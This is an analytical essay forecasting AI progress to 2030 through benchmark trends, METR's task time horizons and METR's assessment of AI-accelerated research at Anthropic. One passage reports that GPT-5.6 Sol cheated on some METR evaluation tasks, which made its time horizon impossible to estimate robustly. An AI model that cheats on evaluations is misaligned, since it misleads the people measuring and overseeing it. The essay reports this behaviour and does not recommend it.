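Progress in biology seems to be slower. Epoch AI was very uncertain about its date for ProtocolQA, though its shorter *What will AI look like in 2030?* omits this caveat. It was even less certain about predicting whether any two proteins will interact, a task on which existing methods produced many false positives. OpenAI's September results use newer biology tests, so they cannot settle these projections, but they allow a comparison of pace with mathematics. From GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, the score on LifeSciBench rose from 59.9% to 60.3%, and on GeneBench Pro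 from 32.3% to 37.1%. The odds of success on GeneBench Pro therefore grew by about a quarter, while those on FrontierMath Tier 4 grew eight-fold. The mathematics figure is rough, because with 41 problems one more failure would have halved it, but the difference is too large for that to explain.

For weather, Epoch AI drew a timeline of milestones rather than fitting a curve, so there is no 2030 score to check. AI forecasts already matched or beat conventional ones from hours to weeks ahead, with improvements of 10% to 30% for variables such as temperature and wind. GenCast, an AI system, can produce a forecast in eight minutes on a single chip, while the leading conventional methods take hours on a supercomputer. Epoch expected the next gains to come in predicting rare events such as hurricanes and in producing more reliable probabilities. It saw the main obstacles as money, access to data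 and permission to install sensors. Larger frontier models would do little to remove these obstacles.

### One scale for many tests

Since models can exhaust a benchmark within a year or two, a forecast to 2030 needs some way of joining old tests to new ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with a method from educational testing, item response theory, which gives each model one number for its ability and each test a number for its difficulty. A mathematics index in Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) works on the same principle, question by question. The predicted chance that a model answers a question correctly is

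1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates weaker models from stronger ones. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A computer adjusts all the numbers together until the predictions come as close as possible to the actual results.

Not every model has to take every test, as long as some models have taken both the older and the newer ones. If an old test has difficulty 130 and a new one has difficulty 150, both with a set to 0.2, a model of ability 150 would score 98% on the old test and 50% on the new one. A model of ability 160 would score 99.8% and 88%. The old test barely distinguishes the two models, but the new one does, and the results of earlier models that took both tests place them on the same scale. Epoch fixed that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5,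 from August 2025, at 150, so a point means only one-twentieth of the gap between those two models.

Progress on the index sped up after about 2024. Epoch AI examined 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and fitted two connected straight lines to the record scores. In the best fit, the lines meet in April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before then and by 15.5 points a year afterwards, 1.85 times as fast. Repeating the calculation on resampled data gave a 90% interval of 1.3 to 3.1 for this ratio, and the change could have come between March 2023 and August 2024. Only 17 models had set a record, which is few for dating a change of pace.

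The timing fits the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. In its April 2026 study, Epoch AI compared eight types of curve by how well each predicted results not used to fit it. For the ECI, METR's time horizons and the mathematics index, the best was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models began with a jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several steadily accelerating curves predicted the results nearly as well, and the choice of curve matters a good deal for 2030. After a single change of pace, progress would continue at the new rate, while steady acceleration would make each year's gain larger than the last.

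Using data up to September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that scores were rising by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for other models. This difference in pace is separate from the later 1.9-fold acceleration inside Anthropic. Extending the faster line gives a record of about 170 at the start of 2027, with a 90% interval of 166 to 176. Claude Fable 5 held the record at 162.5 from June until at least mid-August, when the line was at 164.5. The record was then about seven weeks behind the line, well within the normal scatter. The data ended before GPT-6 Astra was released.

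Epoch did not extend the line to 2030, but another four years at 14 points a year would take the record from 170 to about 226. That gain of 56 points would be one and a half times the gain from GPT-4, which scored 126 in March 2023, to Claude Fable 5. A return to 6 points a year would still bring a large improvement, taking the record to 194, a gain equal to the 24 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. However, the index has no mark for human ability, so neither total shows which kinds of work AI could do.

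### Saturated tests

The six models in OpenAI's September comparison all scored between 92.6% and 96.0% on GPQA, a benchmark of advanced science questions. The test is saturated, and the few remaining errors may come from faulty questions as much as from the models.

Researchers usually replace a test that has become too easy with a harder one, but the harder tests now become too easy quickly too. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., January 2025) introduced a collection of expert-level questions from many disciplines and reported a best score of 8%. By September 2026, according to OpenAI, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 65.0% with tools and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 74.2% for Fable 5.2. Astra was well ahead on FrontierMath but well behind on this exam, and a single index number hides that difference.

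The ARC-AGI tests are meant to measure how well AI handles unfamiliar problems. Astra scored 98.5% on the first version and 95.0% on the second. The third, ARC-AGI-3, puts an agent into a series of unknown games without instructions, so it has to work out the rules and the goal. Every frontier model scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026, according to *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026).

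Six months later, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave Astra 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model carry forward its own notes, and 99.9% with software that also preserves its hidden reasoning from one step to the next. The higher score cost less to obtain, at $19,000 compared with $26,000. The standard setup is the fairer basis for comparing developers, while the other is closer to what a customer can get from the model. A forecaster has to use the same setup throughout, because switching from the standard setup to the other would add 37 points of apparent progress without any change in the model. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 reached 79% on the standard setup in November.

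### Leaked questions

Test questions that leak into training data can inflate a model's score, and OpenAI checked for this in cybersecurity. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra's training data might have included information about those flaws, OpenAI built a second version from flaws that became known between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell to 39.0%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 78.5% to 5.5%.

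Leakage need not explain the whole drop, since the newer flaws may have been harder to exploit. But anyone who took the 100% at face value would have badly overestimated the model. The improvement from one model to the next still showed on the fresh flaws, where Astra's odds of success were eleven times Sol's. Epoch AI made a similar argument about trends in general: developers also tuned models to past benchmarks, yet solving those benchmarks still went along with real gains in ability. This is a good reason to trust the direction of a curve, but a weaker one to trust the date at which it reaches the top, because leaked answers bring that date forward.

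Test makers can keep questions private. OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the original 48 Tier 4 problems and their solutions, while Epoch AI held back the other 20. If leakage had been helping, GPT-5.2 Pro should have done better on the 28. Epoch AI found that it solved 18% of them and 50% of the problems OpenAI had never seen. Astra missed only one problem out of 41, so it missed at most one of those Epoch AI had held back.

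Questions that nobody has answered offer even better protection. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) describes a set of unsolved problems, launched in July, for which a program checks each proposed solution and a mathematician then confirms it. Another set consists of open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model gets one attempt at each of these, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. By 29 October people or AI systems had solved 17 of them, and Epoch AI noted that the training data of every model it had tested ended before the first solution. Some of the problems may be impossible to solve, however, so nobody knows the highest achievable score, and forecasters can't tell where an S-curve fitted to the scores should level off.

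### Abilities that the curves leave out

Benchmark designers prefer tasks that a computer can mark. SWE-bench Verified includes only bugs whose fix can be confirmed by an automatic test, so almost all of them require changes to only one or two files. FrontierMath asks for a number or a short expression, which a model can sometimes find by brute-force calculation without understanding the problem. Developers use the same kind of automatic marking to train their models, so scores rise fastest on the tasks that are easiest to mark.

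Epoch AI warned that the speed-up since 2024 may be less general than it looks, because its evidence came mostly from programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers. It found no speed-up on WeirdML, the fourth measure in its study. That test gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions for which developers had not been training models. This result is only a hint, since there was just a year of data from before reasoning models. The mathematical proofs of 2026 are far more impressive than short numerical answers, but they don't show that the speed-up is general, because a computer can check them too. Evidence about work that can't be checked this way has to come from real jobs.

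Abilities that appear suddenly cause the opposite error. While every model scores zero on a test, a forecaster has no trend to extend. The March scores on ARC-AGI-3, for example, did not indicate what the September scores would be. All-or-nothing marking makes such jumps look sharper. If a model gets each step of a ten-step task right 80% of the time, it completes the whole task 11% of the time. At 95% per step it succeeds 60% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. A forecaster who could measure the separate steps would notice the improvement much earlier.

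Epoch AI offered its projections as a minimum. In 2025 it could not find a benchmark that properly covered large, open-ended software projects, such as developing a new database from a general description of what it should do, so it could not project progress on them.

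## Projecting the length of tasks AI can complete

METR's time horizon measures tasks by how long they would take a skilled person, so it gives planners a better idea of what work AI could do than the Epoch Capabilities Index does. The AI agent itself usually works several times faster than the person would.

### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and timed people doing most of them. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out the right file from a list of four names. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. One eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Professionals with an average of about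 five years' experience made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than it would an ordinary average. The researchers estimated the lengths of the 21 tasks for which they had no human times.

AI agents then attempt the same tasks, about eight times each in the 2025 study. A program scores each attempt, and METR counts it as a success or a failure. When scores fall on a scale, an attempt succeeds if it reaches a human level of performance.

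Finally, METR fits a curve to each agent's results. The predicted chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the agent's time horizon, and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula closely resembles the one behind the capabilities index, but with human time in place of a difficulty worked out from the AI models' own scores. For an agent with a time horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, the odds of success fall to a quarter each time the task gets five times longer:

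| Time the task takes a person | Odds of success | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 24 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 10 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 50 hours | 1 to 16 | 6% |

This agent's 80% time horizon is 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% time horizon. In the 2025 data, the 80% time horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50% time horizon.

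### How fast the time horizon has grown

The seven-month doubling time in the 2025 study (207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days) comes from a trend line that starts in 2019 with GPT-2, which had a time horizon of two seconds. The 80% time horizon doubled at almost the same rate. But o3 was already well above the trend line.

In January 2026 METR (2026) released version 1.1 of the measure, with 228 tasks. The doubling time now depends a good deal on which models and tasks go into the calculation:

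| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| From 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| From 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| From 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Some of the faster growth in version 1.1 comes from the new tasks. They lowered the time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. The start date matters even more. The two GPT-4 versions came out eight months apart in 2023 and had nearly identical time horizons of about three and a half minutes, so a trend that begins in 2024 leaves out a period of almost no growth.

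Multiplying task length by the same amount also doesn't always increase difficulty by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates how hard METR's tasks are for AI and finds that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are ten-fold increases. AI models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range in 2024, which must have exaggerated that year's progress but can't explain the growth since then. According to figures in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the time horizon rose from 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024 to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, doubling every three and a half months, all above that range. Even at 5 hours, the bottom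 of METR's range for Opus 4.6, the doubling time would be under five months.

The speed surprised METR's own staff. Ajeya Cotra, who works there, wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the long-run trend implied a time horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. By May, METR already estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimated that time horizons had recently grown about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024, but predicted a return to slower growth in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers could very quickly expand reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, while it used little of their compute, but can't once it takes up a large share.

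No later model has a robust time horizon estimate that settles whether that slowdown has begun. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found that it cheated on some tasks. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the model's time horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR excluded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success. METR considered none of the three estimates robust.

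*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new test set has much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still growing exponentially.

### From 12 hours to December 2030

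There are 58 months between February 2026 and December 2030. If the time horizon starts at 12 hours and doubles every seven months, it doubles 8.3 times and reaches about 3,700 hours. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is nearly two years of one person's work. The rate matters enormously:

| Doubling time | Doublings by December 2030 | 50% time horizon | In working years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 8.3 | 3,700 hours | 2 |
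| 131 days | 13.5 | 136,000 hours | 70 |
| 4 months | 14.5 | 280,000 hours | 140 |
| 89 days | 19.8 | 11 million hours | 5,600 |

Each row uses a doubling time estimated from real data. The starting point is also uncertain, since METR's interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. On the seven-month trend, the projected task length could therefore be anywhere from nine months to ten years of work, a 13-fold range. Changing the doubling time from seven months to four has a larger effect, multiplying the result by 74.

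Projected dates for nearer milestones depend less on the assumed doubling time. Kwa and colleagues expected a time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. The horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, less than four doublings short of that. It would reach one month in about May 2028 if it doubles every seven months, and in May 2027 if it doubles every four. For software tasks like METR's, the two trends are therefore only a year apart at this milestone, and they diverge widely only after it.

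The second *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, sounds far more cautious. It projects that AI could complete software tasks lasting days by 2030, based on an 80% success rate and the slower trend, in which task length doubles every seven months. If an agent can do half-hour tasks 80% of the time at the end of 2025, seven doublings would bring it to 64 hours, or eight working days, in January 2030. Its 50% time horizon would be about five times longer, and another eleven months of growth would roughly triple both figures. So most of the difference between "days" and "years" comes from the success rate, the starting model and the month in 2030, and the forecasters need not disagree about AI.

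The cautious figure already looks low for tasks of this type. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam's November 2026 critique of the measure, gives Claude Mythos Preview an 80% time horizon of four hours. Eight more doublings at the slow pace would raise that to about 1,000 hours, or half a working year, by the end of 2030.

### Too few long tasks

METR can accurately estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time only if the test set includes many tasks the agent fails. Version 1.1 has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only 5 of them, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or longer, so one more success or failure on those tasks can move the result by many hours. METR's David Rein called the figure for Opus 4.6 "extremely noisy".

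Errors in the measured human times affect the estimated growth rate of AI time horizons less than the time horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, November 2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for small samples, failed human attempts and guessed task lengths. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%. The time horizons were less certain. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a plausible systematic error could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. If every time horizon is wrong by the same factor, the trend line moves up or down but its slope stays the same. With a seven-month doubling time, an error of 2.3 times shifts the date of any milestone by about eight months. The slope would change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, because those tasks would look shorter than they are. ErnestScribbler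 did not have the data to check this.

Adding longer tasks helps, but only up to a point. A single human attempt at a 3,700-hour task would take more time than all 800 attempts behind the 2025 study combined. METR could pay people to spend a week on a task, perhaps a month. But nobody is going to time a representative sample of two-year software projects, and the models being tested would be obsolete by the time the attempts were over. METR can therefore estimate the upper part of the projection indirectly at best.

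### Tidy tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, come with clear instructions, and have a result a program can check. Most jobs are messier. For instance, a worker has to find out what a colleague wanted or notice that a request makes no sense.

Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring their longer tasks for 16 kinds of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Agents did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at about the same rate on the messier half as on the tidier half. This is METR's best reply to the objection, because a constant handicap only delays each milestone. However, even the messier half consisted of tasks that a program could score, and METR acknowledges that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

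Familiarity with the work also makes a large difference. METR's contractors start each task without background knowledge, as a new employee would. On a small set of changes to METR's own software, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintain it, and the agents' results were consistent with the contractors' times. By that ratio, a task that takes a contractor 12 hours would take an experienced insider between 40 minutes and about two and a half hours. The smaller numbers are the better guide for an employer who wants to know how much of an insider's work AI can do.

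OpenAI has since measured its agents on its own research tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A line through the two groups puts the 50% time horizon at roughly 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. This implies a doubling time of about five months, though the estimate is crude because it rests on only four numbers. The tasks agents can complete in real research therefore seem to be much shorter than those they can complete in METR's tests, but to be lengthening at a similar rate.

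Naam is more pessimistic. He estimates that, at an 80% success rate, OpenAI's agents can handle real tasks of about 16 minutes and Google's can handle tasks of about 9 minutes. The OpenAI figure already allows for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Extrapolations of METR's trend are 33 times higher than the OpenAI figure and 41 times higher than the Google one, and Naam finds that the gap is widening.

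Part of that gap comes from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR measured four hours for Mythos Preview, 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. That is within the 5- to 18-fold difference between contractors and insiders, if OpenAI's estimates reflect how long its own researchers would take. But OpenAI has newer models than Mythos Preview, so familiarity with the work probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Naam's point about growth is harder to dismiss. Between March and October, the odds of success at OpenAI rose 3.6-fold on the longer group of tasks and 2.9-fold on the shorter one. If gains are smaller still on very short tasks, the 80% time horizon will hardly move while the 50% one climbs. That could happen if agents fail at many short jobs for reasons unrelated to length, such as missing information. The slower 80% trend would be the relevant one for work without close supervision.

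AI models are weaker still at work that requires judgement. In its November update, METR had models design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reported. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR did rate recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Nobody has a scale for the quality of research ideas, so a doubling time can't be calculated for it, and Matt Putz of METR expects trends on work that requires judgement to remain hard to establish.

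### Other kinds of work

METR has also estimated time horizons in other domains and found similar exponential growth but very different levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. For example, an agent might have a time horizon of ten hours in programming and six minutes in some other job. A 100-fold increase takes 6.6 doublings, which is nearly four years at the seven-month pace and a little over two at the four-month pace. The time horizon in a job that far behind software in early 2026 could therefore reach 12 hours between 2028 and the end of 2029, if it grows as quickly.

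That condition is doubtful for many jobs. Even within programming, the rate varies. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of small software repairs, the time horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's tasks for models of the same period. Kwa and colleagues suspected the human time estimates for the easier repairs were too short. Measurements are also scarcest for work that is hard to check, as with benchmarks in general.

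On average across many software tasks, the time a task takes people predicts AI's success well, but it may be a poor guide for a particular job. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord noted that AI has trouble with some spatial puzzles that people solve quickly, and is fast at other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

### How reliable an agent has to be

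An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if a person can easily check its work, as a programmer can by running tests, but it is much less useful for changing a hospital's records. Ord pointed out that agents reach an 80% success rate on tasks of a given length about two doublings after they reach 50%, or 14 months at the slower pace.

Many jobs require more than 80% reliability. METR does not report a 99% time horizon, because measuring it would require many very short tasks and a few faulty ones would distort the result. It expects such a measure to grow at a similar rate. If the 80% time horizon is one fifth of the 50% one and the fitted curve holds up to 99% reliability, the 99% time horizon is about 200 times shorter than the 50% one. For Opus 4.6, that means three and a half minutes instead of 12 hours. Agents would then complete 12-hour tasks with 99% reliability in about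 August 2030 if the time horizon doubles every seven months, or in about September 2028 if it doubles every four.

These dates depend heavily on how success rates fall as tasks get longer. Ord considered whether success has a half-life, meaning that an agent is equally likely to go wrong in each successive minute of a task. The 99% time horizon would then be only about 70 times shorter than the 50% horizon, or ten minutes for Opus 4.6, and AI would reach 99% success on 12-hour tasks almost a year earlier at the seven-month pace.

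Retrying failed tasks helps less than a 50% success rate would suggest. METR looked at how GPT-5 did on tasks close to its time horizon and found that it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would therefore not raise its success rate much beyond two thirds. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance, at least one of five attempts would succeed 97% of the time. But a company that learns which tasks GPT-5 always completes can hand those over without supervision.

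### Long time horizons and full automation

METR rejects the idea that an AI with an eight-hour time horizon could automate every eight-hour job, because its tasks are tidier and narrower than most work. It is less clear whether some longer time horizon would be enough. People don't have a sharp limit on the length of task they can do. A competent engineer can usually keep a project going for years by noticing mistakes, asking for help and changing the plan. An AI that could do the same would have an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling would never reach.

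One response is that growth must then speed up. A hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a definite date, would describe AI that catches up with people at tasks of every length. METR fitted such a curve to data on models up to March 2025 and found that an exponential fitted much better. Those data end before most of the recent acceleration, so the test doesn't settle the question. The AI Futures Model, which forecasts when AI will automate its own development, allows doubling times to get shorter.

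Full automation may also be possible without very long time horizons. Organisations divide large projects into pieces that take a few days or weeks, and an AI that could divide the work and check the pieces might need a time horizon of only a month or so. But planning the division is itself one of the long, untidy tasks that METR's test set mostly lacks.

The largest projections also mean little, for a related reason. METR counts a job as one long task only if nobody can easily split it into independent parts, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Projects of 140 working years are almost always done by teams, and no one has ever completed one alone. On the four-month trend, AI's time horizon would pass the length of a 40-year career in about April 2030, and after that it would no longer correspond to anything one person does.

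## How far AI is speeding up AI research

The trends in test scores and task length could steepen if AI did more of the work of improving AI. To produce a better model, researchers think of changes to its design or training, write code to try them, run experiments on large numbers of chips, and use the results to decide what to try next. An AI that takes over part of this work makes the next model arrive sooner. That model can take over more of the work, which speeds up the one after it. This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, though people use the term loosely. The Indian Express reserves it for an AI that designs and builds its successor with no human help. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, used it in September 2026 for AI's growing ability to build the next generation of AI, which has already begun.

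AI can speed up AI research without making progress accelerate, because researchers find the easy improvements first and then need more and more work to keep up the same pace. Suppose that a new generation of models takes a year to develop, and that each generation doubles the speed of research. If every generation takes the same amount of work, the following ones take six months, three months and six weeks, and even an endless series would fit into two years. But if each generation takes twice as much work as the one before, every generation still takes a year.

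### Faster researchers and faster progress

Labour uplift is how many times more productive AI makes the people who do the research. Acceleration of progress is how many times faster AI's abilities improve than in some earlier period, and it is usually much smaller than labour uplift. If half of a 100-day project is coding and AI makes the coding 12 times faster, the coding takes about 4 days and the whole project about 54, so the project goes about 1.85 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the other 50 days would remain, so the project could go at most twice as fast. METR did not use this illustration to reach the estimates below.

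A limited supply of chips also slows research, because researchers who work faster still have to wait for their experiments to run. Thomas Kwa of METR cites a rough formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the speed of research equals labour uplift (how many times more productive staff become) to the power of 0.55, times the growth in compute to the power of 0.45. With the same chips, staff would have to become about 3.5 times as productive to double the speed of research. The exponents are a judgement and nobody has measured them directly, so this figure is a rough guide.

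### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Until 2026 outsiders relied mostly on what AI companies chose to publish. That year Anthropic let METR examine its internal data from 12 August to 29 October. METR published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR held about 15 interviews and received data on training compute, the efficiency of training methods, headcount, spending on AI agents and the scores of unreleased models. Anthropic turned down a few requests it considered too sensitive. It did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models.

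METR's main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models' scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). In one year, Anthropic made about as much progress on benchmarks as in the previous two years.

METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence it could not publish. Most of the staff on the project concluded that, on well-specified tasks, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They disagreed among themselves, and would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The range matters for 2030. If Anthropic kept up the doubled pace from the end of October 2026 to the end of 2030, those 50 months would bring as much progress as 100 months at the old pace. They would bring 65 months'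 worth at 1.3 times the old pace, and 150 months' worth at 3 times.

The estimate rose over the autumn as new models appeared. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5 put the acceleration at a factor of 1.5 or more, according to Mowshowitz. The figure for Claude Haiku 5.5 was 1.7, and METR's was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explained. Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and has since said he was seriously wrong.

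METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled, AI would have raised it from 1 to 1.8, and other causes would have added the remaining 0.2. METR thought other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the findings, Luisa Rodriguez said that a burst of hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

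The timing also fits, since Claude became able to write code by itself for hours around the same date. But timing is weak evidence, and most of METR's case for the 80% figure is in the part that Anthropic removed.

Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant, and one described giving Claude ten ideas at once to "just see what sticks". METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers had seen early signs of such contributions. According to Anthropic figures reported by 80,000 Hours, Claude did almost none of the company's research from start to finish early in the year and about a quarter by August, under human supervision.

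### Doubts about the doubling

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR admitted that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. The estimate of "about twice as fast" is therefore closer to expert testimony than to a published measurement. METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

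The published part depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny reported that METR's alternative calculations gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, although 80,000 Hours noted that almost all of them were near 2. When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration was only 1.4. One possible explanation is that Anthropic's earlier results understated its abilities and some of its apparent progress was catching up, which would make the doubling a poor guide to the frontier as a whole. Another is that its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's finding, but checking the comparison against public data convinced him of it.

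METR suggested that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any ratio that uses it as the baseline. If the normal pace were 25% faster than the one METR measured, the ratio would fall from 1.9 to about 1.5.

Toby Ord suggested that the scores partly reflect a one-off jump in ability, which tends to follow a much bigger training run like the one that produced Claude Mythos. Allowing for the jump, he found that progress was only about 1.4 times as fast as before. METR's finding on compute doesn't fully answer this, because compute can grow at a steady average rate and still reach the finished models in jumps. The later models provide better evidence against Ord's explanation. After a one-off jump, scores should go back to rising at the old rate, and new models should pull the estimated acceleration down. But Anthropic finished training three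 more internal models between July and October, and the newer results raised the estimate from 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz argued that the public models alone are consistent with a single step at Mythos, but that the internal ones rule it out. Even Ord's figure would be a substantial acceleration.

METR does not know how far work that is harder to grade has sped up, so the index may overstate the overall gain. But the index has sometimes understated progress. AI's mathematics scores, for example, have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that had been open for decades.

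Nobody has published a comparable outside assessment of another developer's pace of progress. The Indian Express reported that OpenAI says it is "making strong progress" towards an AI researcher by March 2028, meaning a model that can advance deep learning and alignment. OpenAI's agents have improved quickly on the company's own research tasks, but inferring a pace of progress from their success rate requires knowing how much those tasks matter. The same goes for the share of Google's new code that AI generates.

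### Anthropic's response and its threshold

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In the statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed that AI was speeding up research but found it "hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drives the speed-up would give away commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks.

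Anthropic has set a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to fit two years of progress into one. By then it plans to have made its models much harder to steal and to be monitoring all of its internal AI development. In April 2026 it judged itself "well short" of such a doubling. In its August risk report it said that AI was making research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It was less confident of this than before because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, according to Benzinga (2026).

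In the less reassuring private version of the August report, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR also concluded that the public version understated the acceleration.

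Anthropic has since changed its position. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, described the model's effect on the pace of research as in line with current trends. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it still did not treat the threshold as crossed, which annoyed Mowshowitz (*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). But according to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic declared in its latest filing for its stock-market listing that it had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expects from its next models. It was still evaluating the implications.

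Whether research is "twice as fast" depends partly on the baseline. METR compared October 2026 with a period in which Anthropic was already using AI for some of its coding. In August Anthropic compared its pace with what it would have been without AI, which should give a higher figure from the same facts. Counting only the acceleration that AI caused gives a lower figure. A company that is close to doubling its pace can therefore land above or below two, depending on the method.

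### What staff report

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In informal Slack polls, users of the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double the figure for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. In a March survey, the median estimate was four times.

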